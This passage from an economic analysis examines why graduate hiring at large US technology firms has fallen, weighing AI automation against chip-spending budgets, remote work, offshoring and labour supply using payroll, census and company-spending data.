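The last share is an estimate. If graduates also made up 15 per cent of hires at the 12 companies in 2019, a 65 per cent fall in graduate hiring and a 25 per cent fall in total hiring would reduce graduates' share to 7 per cent.

Graduates' share of hiring roughly halved by 2024 and has hardly changed since. Graduate hiring kept falling after 2024 because the companies were hiring fewer people of every kind. If the share had stayed at 15 per cent, graduate hiring would have fallen by 25 per cent since 2019 instead of 65 per cent.

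A shortage of cash can't explain why these companies shifted away from hiring new graduates. Meta cut its capital spending in 2023, and Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all had ample free cash flow in 2024. The general fall in hiring since 2025 better fits the idea that capital spending and hiring compete for the same budget, because it came while these four companies were raising capital spending toward almost three times its 2024 level.

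The timing also doesn't fit automation well as an explanation. AI coding tools were much weaker in 2024 than in 2026, so if automation were the cause, graduates' share of hiring should have fallen most in the past two years. Bantock told CIO Dive that the shift towards experienced people began before tools like ChatGPT and has accelerated since. Companies may also have cut junior posts early because they expected the tools to improve.

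The two SignalFire reports cover different groups of companies, so a difference of a few points between them means little. Their figures for start-ups differ much more. The first report put graduate hiring in 2024 more than 30 per cent below 2019, while the second puts it about 76 per cent below. Together, these figures could mean that hiring fell by two-thirds in under two years, which is hard to believe. The second report left out some of the more mature start-ups, which may explain part of the difference.

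Even the smaller of these falls is evidence against budget competition as the main cause. Early-stage start-ups generally don't build data centres, although some spend heavily on rented computing. In the 2026 report, their total hiring was only 4 per cent below its 2019 level and their hiring of engineers was 7 per cent above it, yet they too had become much less willing to take on graduates.

Other data show a later fall. Recent graduates made up nearly three in ten engineering hires at larger technology companies in 2023 but one in ten in 2025, according to Gergely's *State of the software engineering job market in 2026, part 2* (2026). However, 2023 was an unusual year. Semafor's *Tech companies are hiring fewer early career workers, report says* (2025) notes that large companies laid off many senior people that year, which opened more starting positions for graduates. Companies had also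 sharply reduced their hiring of experienced people, which would have raised graduates' share even if companies hired no more graduates than before. Gergely also reports that large technology companies have taken on fewer engineering interns since 2022, which suggests that the decline began before the chip boom.

### More engineers, fewer juniors

*Artificial Intelligence Isn't Killing the Software Engineer (Yet)* (2026), by Pave, a company that provides pay data to employers, draws on workforce data from more than 9,000 companies. The two lowest job grades in Pave's data fell from 22.9 per cent of all software engineers in late 2023 to 16.7 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, while two of the senior grades rose from 9.1 to 11.6 per cent. A fixed set of companies hired 9 per cent more software engineers in 2025 than in 2024.

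Pave's percentages cover all employees, so they change slowly when hiring changes. Suppose a company has 1,000 engineers, 229 of them in the junior grades, and promotes each junior after three years. It must hire about 76 juniors a year to replace those it promotes. To reduce the number of juniors to 167 in seven quarters, it would have to cut hiring by almost half, to about 41 a year. A smaller cut would be enough if the company had hired an unusually large group in 2021 and 2022, because many of those people would have been promoted by 2025. The pandemic hiring boom therefore probably explains some of the fall in Pave's figures.

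Fortune (2026) reported a steeper decline by age, finding that the share of technology workers aged 21 to 25 halved between 2023 and mid-2025. Companies may be filling some junior posts with older people. SignalFire found that employers were advertising junior roles and giving them to experienced candidates, so the number of junior posts may overstate the openings for graduates.

Junior hiring can fall while demand for engineers rises. Bantock says that companies have an endless backlog of software work, so engineers who become more productive have more to do. In the earlier model of automation, this corresponds to a high η, meaning that cheaper software greatly increases demand. But that model treats all workers alike. If AI can replace much of a beginner's work but mainly helps experienced engineers, a company might hire more engineers overall but fewer juniors.

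Advertised vacancies for software engineers fell from 2022, after the pandemic boom, but they have also been rising since about mid-2025. According to Gergely, top companies were advertising 7 per cent more software engineering jobs in June 2026 than a year earlier, and 60 per cent more AI engineering jobs. However, Poleg's vacancy index was still well below its 2021 level in the second quarter of 2026.

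This recovery coincided with the biggest increase in chip spending so far, which is evidence against the idea that chip spending is diverting money from software hiring in general. But graduates have gained little from the recovery. In student job-market data, postings by technology companies fell by 9 per cent in a year, according to Central Washington University's *What 2025 taught us about the labor market* (2026).

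### Unemployment among recent graduates

The unemployment rate for recent graduates fell to 5.2 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, its lowest in more than a year, according to *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026). The Federal Reserve Bank of New York compiles this rate for people aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree. It was about 5.7 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 and 3.6 per cent in March 2019. Underemployment, the share of graduates working in jobs that don't usually require a degree, rose from 41.5 to 42.5 per cent between the first and third quarters of 2026.

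The bank also publishes figures by subject, which come from a different survey and cover only 2024. Techstrong IT reports them as follows.

| Measure | Computer science | Computer engineering | All subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 7.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Underemployment | 19.1% | 15.8% | 39.4% |
| Median early-career pay | $87,000 | $90,000 | $58,000 |

Computer-science graduates are more likely than other graduates to be out of work, but those with jobs are much more likely to be in a graduate job. If the underemployment rates cover only people in work, about 75 per cent of computer-science graduates in the labour force had a graduate job in 2024, compared with 58 per cent of all recent graduates. Some computer-science graduates may prefer to keep looking for a well-paid software job instead of taking work in a shop.

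The computer-science rate was 6.1 per cent in 2023, so it appears to have risen by almost a percentage point in a year, though that could be chance. Economic Innovation Group's *A viral chart on recent graduate unemployment is misleading* points out that the survey reaches few young people with any particular degree, so the margins of error are huge.

The national unemployment rate for all graduates is an even weaker guide to technology hiring, because severe cuts at 12 technology companies might have little effect on it. The information sector employs only 2.3 per cent of young graduates, according to *Class of 2026* by the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a think tank. If that sector dismissed a tenth of its young graduates and none found other work, graduate unemployment would rise by only about 0.2 percentage points. EPI attributes most of graduates' recent difficulties to low hiring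 across all industries.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for a spike in unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 in the summer of 2026. They compared June, July and August with the same months in earlier years, because this group's unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher in those months than in the rest of the year. They found no spike, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. The result didn't change when they included graduates who wanted a job but had stopped looking or not yet started.

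### More computer-science graduates

US universities have produced many more computer scientists since the early 2010s, which may have made it harder for each to find work. Researchers at Oxford Economics, a forecasting company, link graduate unemployment to a change in technology hiring combined with "strong labor supply growth", according to NewsNation's *Recent college graduates increasingly unemployed, research finds*.

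A larger supply of graduates can explain higher unemployment, but it can't easily explain why companies hire fewer of them. If the number of graduates competing for 90 jobs rises from 100 to 150, the number left without one rises from ten to 60, but companies still hire 90. If anything, more candidates should lower graduates' pay and encourage companies to hire more of them. SignalFire counts people who got jobs, so the 65 per cent fall must come mainly from employers' decisions.

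Central Washington University reports that students in the class of 2026 have submitted 23 applications per job, compared with 11 for the class of 2023. The increase partly reflects tougher competition, but each student may also be sending more applications, perhaps with the help of AI.

Competition from experienced workers, including laid-off workers, is a better explanation. SignalFire finds that there are more experienced candidates per technology opening than at any time in the past decade.

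### Hiring abroad and visas

Companies may have offered fewer first jobs at home partly because they moved junior software work to cheaper countries, but offshoring doesn't explain the broader pattern well. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) found that early-career workers' share of new hires had fallen since 2022 in many developed countries. Its data cover the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, so a move of American jobs to London or Toronto can't be the whole explanation. Companies in all four countries could still have moved jobs to India.

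US payroll records provide some evidence that offshoring isn't the only cause. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, found that young workers also lost ground in AI-exposed jobs that can't easily be done from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. These jobs are also hard to move abroad. But few people at Meta or Microsoft do such work, and software development is much easier to move.

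US visa policy changed too late to explain most of the fall. In September 2025 the government introduced a $100,000 fee for many new H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled foreign workers. By then, graduate hiring had fallen by more than half. The fee could also lead companies either to hire more American graduates or to open more jobs abroad.

### Does remote work make beginners less attractive?

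Remote work became common well before the chip boom, and it could make beginners harder to train. A new programmer in an office can ask a colleague for help or watch how others work, but both are harder when the team is at home or spread across several cities.

Lambert and Schindler's model treats a junior employee as an investment. A junior takes up some of a senior colleague's time and may add little at first, but becomes more valuable after learning the job. In simplified notation, a junior's total value to the company is

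*V_J* = (*c* + *pV_S*) / (*r* + *p* + *d*).

*V_S* is the value of a senior employee, and *c* is the yearly profit from the junior after pay and supervision costs. The yearly rates are *p* for promotion to a senior role, *d* for leaving the company and *r* for interest. Remote work can lower *c* because supervision takes more time, and it can lower *p* because juniors learn more slowly.

In a hypothetical example, a senior is worth $300,000 to the company. A junior brings in $10,000 a year after pay and supervision, and promotion takes three years on average. If 15 per cent of juniors leave each year and the interest rate is 5 per cent, a junior is worth about $206,000. If remote work adds $30,000 a year to the cost of supervision and delays promotion to four years, the junior's value falls to $122,000. If juniors and seniors are equally hard to recruit, the model predicts that juniors' share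 of hires falls from 41 to 29 per cent.

To test the idea, Lambert and Schindler used data on 243 million new hires, taken from online CVs, and 407 million job advertisements from 2017 to 2025. They compared occupations that people can easily do from home, such as financial analyst, with those they can't, such as carpenter. The estimates imply that by 2025 about one in 20 financial analyst hires had shifted from junior to senior positions, relative to carpenters.

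When Lambert and Schindler examined AI exposure alone, it predicted a similar fall. But exposure to AI overlaps heavily with exposure to remote work, since software developers rank near the top for both and electricians near the bottom. When the researchers included both kinds of exposure in the same analysis, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank and was often indistinguishable from zero.

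They also found that companies that offered remote work in job advertisements in 2021 and 2022 went on to hire relatively fewer juniors than other companies with a similar mix of occupations. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of occupations, although the companies that offered remote work may have differed in other ways. For example, some may have hired too many people during the pandemic.

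Brynjolfsson and colleagues reached a different conclusion using records from ADP, a large payroll company. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 per cent relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for remote work with Lambert and Schindler's measure reduced the gap only to 15 per cent. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires.

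The disagreement may come from the data. Payroll records don't depend on people updating their profiles, but they cover only ADP's clients. Brynjolfsson and colleagues defined juniors by age, whereas Lambert and Schindler used job titles and work histories. A 35-year-old who takes a first programming job could count as junior by title and work history but not by age. The payroll data also run to mid-2026, so they could include an effect of AI that had not appeared by 2025. Neither study shows what caused the decline.

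Evidence on unemployment gives some further support to remote work as an explanation. *Fairlie and Wu*'s data for 2026 show some link between graduate unemployment and how easily people can do an occupation remotely. In what they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation, economists writing for the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, estimate that remote work can explain 64 per cent of the rise in young graduates' unemployment between 2017–19 and 2022–24. Nick Bloom, who studies remote work at Stanford, cautioned in Built In's *Remote Work May Be a Bigger Threat to New Grads Than AI* that the pandemic's disruption may also have harmed these graduates.

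Comparing occupations can't show whether remote work or AI is the main obstacle to graduate hiring at the 12 large technology companies, because most of their office jobs are both easy to do remotely and exposed to AI. Return-to-office rules may offer a better test. Amazon ordered its office staff back five days a week from January 2025, so if remote work is the main obstacle, Amazon should have become more willing to hire graduates since then. Graduate hiring at the 12 companies as a group has continued to fall, but this doesn't rule out remote work as the main obstacle, because their teams may still be spread across several offices and the group's total doesn't show what happened at Amazon.

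### IBM plans to hire more beginners

IBM said it would triple its US entry-level hiring in 2026. Nickle LaMoreaux, its head of personnel, explained the decision by asking where the company would find experienced staff in three to five years if it stopped recruiting beginners, according to IBM's *The bottom rung returns as AI reshapes entry-level jobs*. The company is redesigning the jobs so that beginners spend less time on routine coding and more on checking AI's work and dealing with clients.

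IBM's article doesn't give the number of entry-level workers the company hired in 2025 or the number it wanted to hire in 2026. If the 2025 number was very small, tripling it would create few jobs, and without that number outsiders can't easily tell whether IBM has kept to its plan. IBM also sells AI tools and advice on using them, so it has a commercial reason to present AI as good for entry-level workers.

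If IBM did carry out the plan, that would count against the idea that AI leaves companies with no use for junior staff. It would be weaker evidence against the idea that chip spending competes with hiring for budget, because IBM is not a hyperscaler and has no comparable chip bill. A similar increase in junior hiring at Meta or Oracle while they were short of cash would be much stronger evidence against that idea.

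## Payroll records of young workers in AI-exposed jobs

Using payroll records, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of young Americans in AI-exposed jobs has fallen well behind employment of young people in other jobs. Leaving technology companies out of the data makes little difference. If chip budgets were the main reason young people struggle to get first jobs, the effect should be greatest at the few companies that buy chips in bulk, but the records suggest that it reaches far beyond them. This fits automation better than budget competition, although two of the researchers' own checks, one on education and one against a national survey, weaken the result considerably.

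### The sample and the exposure ranking

The records come from ADP, which runs payrolls for companies that together employ over 26 million people in the United States. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the ADP clients that had records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026. They counted only full-time staff under 70, which left 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, and defined young workers as those aged 22 to 25.

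Following the same companies throughout prevents new ADP clients from being counted as new jobs, but it also excludes every company that started up or closed during the period. Employment in the sample rose by 6.3 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, twice as fast as total US nonfarm payroll employment, probably because companies that survive tend to grow faster. The sample also contains few very small companies. About 23 per cent of the records come from manufacturing and only 3 per cent from the information sector.

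The researchers ranked more than 600 occupations by AI exposure and divided them into fifths. They mainly used ratings published in 2024 by Eloundou and colleagues, who used OpenAI's GPT-4 to rate how susceptible each occupation's tasks were to automation by language models. These ratings don't measure how employers actually use AI. The most exposed fifth includes customer service representatives, accountants, software developers and receptionists, and the least exposed includes warehouse labourers, cleaners and plumbers.

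The fifths contain similar numbers of occupations but different numbers of workers. In November 2022, the most exposed fifth had 38 per cent of workers and the least exposed had 6 per cent, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the study's main results every month.

ADP has no job title for about 30 per cent of workers, so the researchers filled many of the gaps from the same person's earlier or later records. By June 2026 employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth had fallen by 12 per cent with these titles included, but by only 8 per cent without them.

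### How the study arrives at 19 per cent

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. From then until June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. For every 100 young people in the exposed jobs at the start, there were 89 at the end. If those jobs had grown as fast as the others, there would have been 110:

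0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81.

Employment in the exposed jobs therefore stands 19 per cent below where equal growth would have put it.

About half of that gap comes from growth in less exposed jobs, so it isn't the share of jobs lost. The growth and the losses may also be connected, because a graduate who can't find work as a programmer may take a less exposed job instead. Suppose 1,000 young people work in each group of jobs, and 50 of them move from exposed to less exposed jobs. Exposed jobs shrink by only 5 per cent, to 950, but less exposed jobs grow to 1,050, so this method gives a shortfall of almost 10 per cent.

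Total employment of young workers fell by 2 per cent. In 2022, 57 per cent of them worked in AI-exposed jobs. Their employment in those jobs fell by 11 per cent, which took about 6 percentage points off the total, and growth in other jobs added back about 4.

Over the same period, employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the exposed occupations grew by about 10 per cent. A shortage of money for staff does not easily explain this growth, because experienced workers cost more than beginners.

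The timing doesn't fit budget competition well either. The shortfall had already reached 15 per cent in July 2025, when Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta still had positive twelve-month free cash flow. It took 32 months to reach that level, then grew slightly more slowly, by another 4 points in 11 months, even though chip spending was rising faster than ever. If chip budgets were the main cause, the shortfall should have grown faster. But the same reasoning counts against automation, since AI tools also improved greatly over that year.

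### Young software developers

Software developers are in the most exposed fifth. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's October 2026 update, employment since November 2022 has fallen steeply among developers aged 22 to 25, fallen modestly in the next-youngest groups, and grown among older developers. This agrees with the SignalFire and Pave figures, in which companies kept hiring engineers but wanted fewer beginners.

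Customer service representatives show a similar split by age, although most work for companies with no large chip budget. Stock clerks and home health aides have little AI exposure. Age makes hardly any difference among stock clerks, while young home health aides have gained more jobs than older ones.

After ChatGPT's release, base pay grew somewhat faster for young developers who found or kept jobs than for older developers, though the difference later narrowed. The juniors whom employers stopped hiring may have been mainly lower-paid ones, which would raise average pay among young developers even if nobody got a raise. Base pay also excludes stock and bonuses, which are a large part of pay at big technology companies.

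AI probably did not cause the earliest part of the decline. With the fullest set of controls, the fall in employment among young workers in exposed occupations becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and the Stanford researchers attribute earlier falls to other causes. Chip spending is also unlikely to explain those earlier falls, since Meta, for example, cut its capital spending in 2023.

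### Employers hired fewer people

A group of workers can shrink because fewer people join or because more people leave. To separate the two, Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated the number of people who joined companies during a year, and the number who left, as shares of the number employed at the start of it. Both rates have fallen since 2022 for every age group. Among young people, the leaving rate fell at least as much in the most exposed fifth as in the least exposed fifth, so the gap opened because employers cut hiring more in exposed jobs. This doesn't help to distinguish automation from budget competition, since a company can leave junior posts empty for either reason.

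A general slump in hiring could also produce some of the gap. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so people tend to start them at 22 or later, whereas many warehouse workers start at 18. For example, an office and a warehouse might each employ 1,000 people aged 22 to 25, of whom 250 turn 26 every year. To replace them, the office needs 250 new hires in this age group, but the warehouse needs only 100 because 150 of its younger employees turn 22. If both cut this hiring by a fifth, after a year the office has 50 fewer workers in this age group and the warehouse has 20 fewer.

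This can't be the whole explanation, because there is also a gap among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree. In those groups, starting ages differ less between exposed and unexposed jobs.

### How people use AI in each occupation

The most direct evidence for automation comes from data on how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Anthropic sorts conversations by the occupation they relate to and by whether they automate or complement work. It counts a conversation as automating if the user hands over a whole task or keeps sending back error messages until a program works, and as complementary if the user develops a draft with Claude, asks for an explanation or has Claude check finished work.

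Brynjolfsson and colleagues analyzed how employment growth across occupations related to automating, complementary and total AI use, considering all three together. For 22- to 25-year-olds, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations with one standard deviation (a measure of how widely occupations vary) more automating use. The difference was under 4 points for people aged 26 to 30 and less than 1 point for those over 50. Complementary use had no clear link with young workers' employment and a slightly positive link with that of workers over 40.

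Budget competition would not be expected to produce this pattern, because an employer that cuts a job saves the same salary whether AI could do the work or only help with it. But people often use AI to automate tasks in jobs such as reception work and accounting, and some office work was already becoming more automated before ChatGPT. A longer-term decline in routine office jobs could explain part of the pattern, though it's less clear why it would affect mainly the youngest workers. Claude's users may also differ from the staff of ADP's clients.

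### Leaving out technology companies

To test whether the technology industry was responsible for the gap, the researchers compared the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, first with everyone included and then with computer occupations and technology companies excluded separately. With everyone included, employment of young workers grew by 19.3 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed. The difference was 19.0 points without computer occupations and 16.6 without technology companies. The gap also changes little when the researchers account for occupations' sensitivity to interest rates.

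Most of the gap must therefore come from employers that don't build AI data centres, such as manufacturers, banks and hospitals. They may be paying for AI subscriptions with money they would otherwise spend on staff, but subscriptions are a much smaller commitment than a hyperscaler's capital spending. Chip spending at a handful of companies can't be the main reason young people in exposed jobs have fallen behind across the sample.

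The test is much less informative about the hyperscalers. ADP hides its clients' names from the researchers, so it isn't clear whether the data include any hyperscaler. The technology category covers the information sector and computer systems design, so it may not include Amazon, much of whose business is retail.

The drop from 19.3 to 16.6 points also suggests that young workers did worse at technology companies than elsewhere. Assuming those companies employed 15 per cent of the young workers in the most exposed occupations, their shortfall would be about 35 points, twice that of other employers. Budget competition could explain some of this difference, but so could pandemic overhiring or heavier use of AI. The difference is also uncertain because each estimate has a margin of error of about 6.5 points.

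Employment of young workers in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI fell by 21 per cent in the West, where many of the largest technology companies are based, but by only 7 per cent in the South. It also fell most in the states that use Claude most relative to their workforce. Some places probably have both heavy AI use and large technology employers, so the regional figures can't separate the effects of the two.

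### Comparing jobs at the same company

A company that is short of money might cut hiring in every department. To remove the effect of such general cuts, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared exposed and less exposed jobs within the same company in the same month. In simplified notation, they estimated

log E(*y_fqt*) = *α_fq* + *β_ft* + *γ_qt*.

Here E(*y_fqt*) is the expected number of workers of a given age at company *f*, in exposure group *q*, in month *t*. The term *α_fq* accounts for the usual size of each exposure group at the company, and *β_ft* accounts for any change that affects all the groups equally in that month. The remaining term, *γ_qt*, is the change in group *q* since November 2022 relative to the least exposed group.

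Suppose a company employs 100 young people in its offices and 100 in its warehouse. If it cuts both groups to 80 to pay for servers, *β* absorbs the entire change and *γ* is zero. If it cuts only the office staff to 80, *γ* is log 0.8, or about −0.22. The test therefore removes any decline that affects both groups in the same proportion, whether the cause is chip spending, expensive credit or weak sales.

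By June 2026, young employment had fallen by about 7 per cent in the most exposed group and about 10 per cent in the second most exposed group, relative to the least exposed group at the same company. Across all companies, the gaps were 19 and 16 points, so very roughly a third to two-thirds of the gap remains within companies.

The rest comes from differences between companies. Employers with many young people in exposed jobs seem to have reduced young employment more generally. A budget squeeze could explain this, but so could automation, if AI allowed those companies to manage with fewer young staff of every kind. Employment did not fall furthest in the most exposed group, which counts slightly against automation.

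These estimates are less precise because the test can use only companies that employ young people across the exposure groups. A software company with no young manual workers drops out, though such employers matter most here. Small groups also add noise, since one departure from a group of four is a 25 per cent fall. When the researchers required larger groups, the estimate for the most exposed jobs shrank to 5–6 per cent and was no longer statistically significant. The estimate for the second most exposed group held up, at about 12 per cent.

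In the November 2025 version of the study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues' main result was a 16 per cent decline after allowing for company-wide changes. They have since improved how they match workers to occupations, and the within-company estimates are now much smaller, although the simple gap has widened. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge that the estimates have become more sensitive to technical choices.

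The test can't rule out some kinds of budget cuts to junior staff. The researchers analysed each age group separately, so the results exclude the effect of a cut that hit all of a company's young workers equally, but not one aimed at junior office staff. If a hyperscaler stopped hiring graduate programmers to save money but kept recruiting young technicians for its data centres, the result would look the same as if AI had replaced the programmers. Budget competition might well take this form at Meta or Oracle.

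### Degrees and AI exposure overlap

The estimate shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for the share of each occupation's workers who have a college degree. It falls from 18 points to 9 in a smaller set of companies that they could follow from 2018. In the main sample, which starts in 2021, it falls from 19 points to 6, and the margin of error is wide enough to include both zero and the original estimate.

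The effects of AI exposure and education are hard to separate. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 per cent graduates, so comparing the most and least exposed jobs largely means comparing graduate jobs with non-graduate ones. Adjusting for education removes part of AI's real effect if AI is good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach. But if graduate jobs suffered for another reason, such as disrupted education during the pandemic, the unadjusted figure exaggerates the effect of AI. The researchers treat 18 and 9 points as the ends of a range.

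In occupations where at least 70 per cent of workers have a degree, employment of young workers fell overall, but the change differed much less between jobs with more and less AI exposure. AI exposure therefore explains little about where young employment fell most among graduate jobs.

In occupations where at most 30 per cent of workers have a degree, employment of young workers fell in the jobs most exposed to AI and grew in the least exposed. A slump in demand for graduates can't explain that, so the evidence for automation is stronger for jobs like receptionist than for the engineering jobs graduates seek at large technology companies.

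### A national survey shows a weaker pattern

The researchers also compared their results with the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the US Census Bureau. The table shows the difference in employment growth for young workers between the most and least exposed fifths from 2022 to 2024, in percentage points. The survey figures cover full-time employees, to match the ADP sample.

| Sector | ADP records | Census survey |
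|---|---|---|
| Professional services, information and finance | −23.1 | −21.3 |
| Manufacturing and other goods production | −3.7 | +5.7 |
| Trade, transport and utilities | −10.9 | −4.9 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 |
| Leisure and other services | −8.0 | −1.5 |
| All sectors | −13.2 | −1.9 |

Overall, the survey shows almost no gap, but it agrees closely with the ADP payroll records on professional services, information and finance, which include most technology companies. The ADP sample has relatively more young workers in these sectors, and fewer in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows the opposite pattern. Changes the Census Bureau made in 2024 to how it weights survey answers may explain part of the disagreement. Young people may also have moved to employers outside the ADP sample, in which case the payroll records would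 show these moves as job losses.

The main monthly household survey, the Current Population Survey, is too small to track individual occupations. It reaches only 23 to 48 software developers aged 22 to 25 in a typical month. When the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas combined many occupations in the same survey, it found some decline among workers aged 20 to 24 in the most exposed jobs.

### Government records of new hires

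US government records that link workers to their employers aren't limited to companies that use ADP. *You're (not) Hired*, a 2026 Census Bureau working paper by Tucker, uses these records to study hiring of 22- to 24-year-olds. It compares industries within each state because the published records don't list workers' occupations.

In the most exposed fifth of these state industries, hiring fell as soon as ChatGPT appeared and stayed low. After adjustments, employment of young workers there fell 12 per cent over ten quarters, mainly because employers hired fewer people. This supports the ADP finding that weaker hiring has hurt young workers' employment.

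However, automation does not easily explain the speed of the fall. Employers could hardly have reorganised junior work around ChatGPT within weeks of its release, and the Stanford researchers attribute the earliest declines in their data to other causes. Some employers might have paused hiring because they expected better tools, but an industry already in a slump would show the same sudden fall. Budget competition also fits the timing poorly, because the fall began well before chip spending rose most steeply.

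Tucker's method also can't separate young programmers from young receptionists in the same industry. If software companies cut all their junior hiring to pay for computing, the industry's figures would look much the same as if AI had replaced the programmers.

### Evidence from Canada and France

Canadian evidence gives less support to the view that automation is reducing youth hiring. In autumn 2026, a Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI was to blame for the decline, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*.

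An earlier Statistics Canada study, Mehdi and Frenette's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 regardless of a job's exposure to AI. Mehdi and Frenette could not tell whether recent trends came from AI or from other pressures, including post-pandemic adjustment, rapid population change and trade tensions with the United States. Those pressures make Canada an imperfect comparison, and an effect limited to young people in a few occupations could easily be too small to see in totals for all ages.

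Genre and Parpais reported on a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 companies in France, carried out between late February and early April 2026. Two-thirds of companies with at least 20 employees used generative AI, mainly in support functions. They expected AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years, but did not expect their selling prices to fall significantly. In the earlier model of automation, more jobs are lost when prices hold steady, because companies gain no extra sales to make up for the work that AI takes over.

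## Companies that buy AI services and what happens to their hiring

Most companies that use AI buy no AI chips. They pay a subscription for each user, or a fee that rises with use, and the supplier pays for the hardware. These payments could compete with salaries even more directly than chip purchases do, because the whole bill is deducted from profit straight away. But the typical bill is too small to displace many people. Whether the AI itself reduces hiring is less clear. Studies of companies that adopted AI report results ranging from 12 per cent more entry-level staff to a 45 per cent fall in hiring of junior software engineers, partly because the researchers compared different sets of companies.

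### What a typical company spends

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed 734 senior finance executives at American companies between November 2025 and January 2026 for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026). According to the paper's *Internet Appendix* (2026), the median company expected to invest $35,000 in AI in 2026, but the mean expected investment was $8.3 million.

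A few very large budgets explain the difference. Nine in ten companies expected to invest $750,000 or less. The mean and the reported spread of the answers imply that one company expected to invest at least $2.8 billion, about half the total for all 700 companies that answered.

Subscriptions, services and training make up 65 per cent of AI spending at small companies and 54 per cent at large ones (those with at least 500 employees). Hardware makes up only 7 and 13 per cent, respectively. Median spending per employee is $357 a year at small companies and $258 at large ones. At $357 per employee, a company of 100 people would spend about $36,000 a year, less than the cost of one junior employee.

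Spending on AI services could plausibly start to compete with payroll at around $2,500 per employee. At that rate, a company with 100 employees would spend $250,000, enough to pay perhaps two junior staff. About 15 per cent of small companies and 11 per cent of large ones expected to spend at least $2,500 per employee.

Renting AI also adds little equipment to the typical company's balance sheet. To measure this, Baslandze and colleagues divided the growth in revenue per worker that executives attributed to AI into two parts:

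Δln(*Y*/*L*) = *α*Δln(*K*/*L*) + Δln *A*.

Here *Y* is revenue, *L* the number of workers and *K* the company's capital. The weight *α*, which the researchers set at 0.2 to 0.4 depending on the industry, reflects how much capital contributes to output. *A* covers everything else, such as better products, greater efficiency and higher prices. Executives' answers implied that AI would raise revenue per worker by 1.8 per cent in 2026. Extra capital per worker accounted for about 15 per cent of that gain, or roughly 0.3 percentage points. In the computer boom of the 1990s, capital contributed about as much to productivity growth as everything else.

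The executives expected AI to reduce employment by less than 0.4 per cent in 2026. That is about 500,000 jobs across the economy, with a margin of error from roughly 260,000 to 740,000. Large companies expected their employment to fall by 0.7 per cent, while small ones expected a slight increase. Reducing labour costs was among the weaker motives companies gave for investing in AI.

These forecasts could miss a fall in entry-level hiring. The smallest fall the survey offered as an answer was 1 to 5 per cent, so an executive who planned to leave one post in 200 empty would probably have chosen "little to no change". The question also covered total employment, so the answers would not show a shift from junior to experienced staff.

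### Heavy AI users grew faster

More detailed evidence comes from Ramp, an American company that sells corporate cards and software for paying bills and controlling spending. In *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) linked Ramp's payment records to staff records from Revelio Labs, which builds employment histories from online professional profiles. They matched the records by web address and followed 21,559 US companies from January 2021 to February 2026.

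Ramp's records show whom a company pays, so the researchers could identify payments for chatbots, coding agents and rented AI computing. They dated adoption to the first of three consecutive months in which a company spent at least $100 on AI. This rule excludes companies where an employee only tried a tool once, but it also misses companies whose staff use free tools or that pay AI suppliers outside Ramp.

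Kharazian and colleagues ranked companies by AI spending per employee, using spending in the first three months after adoption and headcount just before it. They counted the top third as heavy users.

| | Heavy users | Light users | Never adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 1,664 | 3,969 | 15,926 |
| Average headcount | 27 | 193 | 104 |
| Monthly AI spending per employee | $34 | $3 | |
| Median headcount growth in the previous year | 8.9% | 5.4% | 1.6% |

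Even the heavy users spent only $34 a month, or about $400 a year, close to the median that small companies reported in the executive survey.

The researchers compared heavy users with companies that had not yet adopted AI but would later become heavy users, and adjusted for broad industry. After adoption, heavy users had 10.2 per cent more staff than the comparison group and 12 per cent more entry-level staff (the lowest two of Revelio's seven grades). The average heavy user had about ten entry-level employees before adoption, so 12 per cent is roughly one extra person. Light users showed no clear change.

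The 10.2 per cent is an average across the months after adoption, so it understates the eventual gap between the two groups. The gap was 2 per cent after three months, 7 per cent after six, 21 per cent after a year and 57 per cent after two years, although the researchers could follow few companies for that long.

In this sample, companies with higher AI bills hired more, including at entry level. If AI bills were reducing the money available for payroll, these companies should have hired less, other things being equal. But they may have differed from the rest of the sample in other ways that affected hiring.

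### Growing companies also buy more AI

Companies that adopted AI were already growing faster than those that never did, and 34 per cent had venture capital backing, compared with under 10 per cent of the others. Kharazian and colleagues therefore put little weight on comparisons with companies that never adopted. Comparing adopters with companies that adopted later makes the groups much more alike, but it doesn't explain why one company adopted AI a year before another.

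Suppose a start-up raises $10 million in March, then buys coding tools and starts recruiting in April. A similar start-up does the same a year later. In the meantime, the first company grows faster because of the funding, but the comparison makes AI look like the cause.

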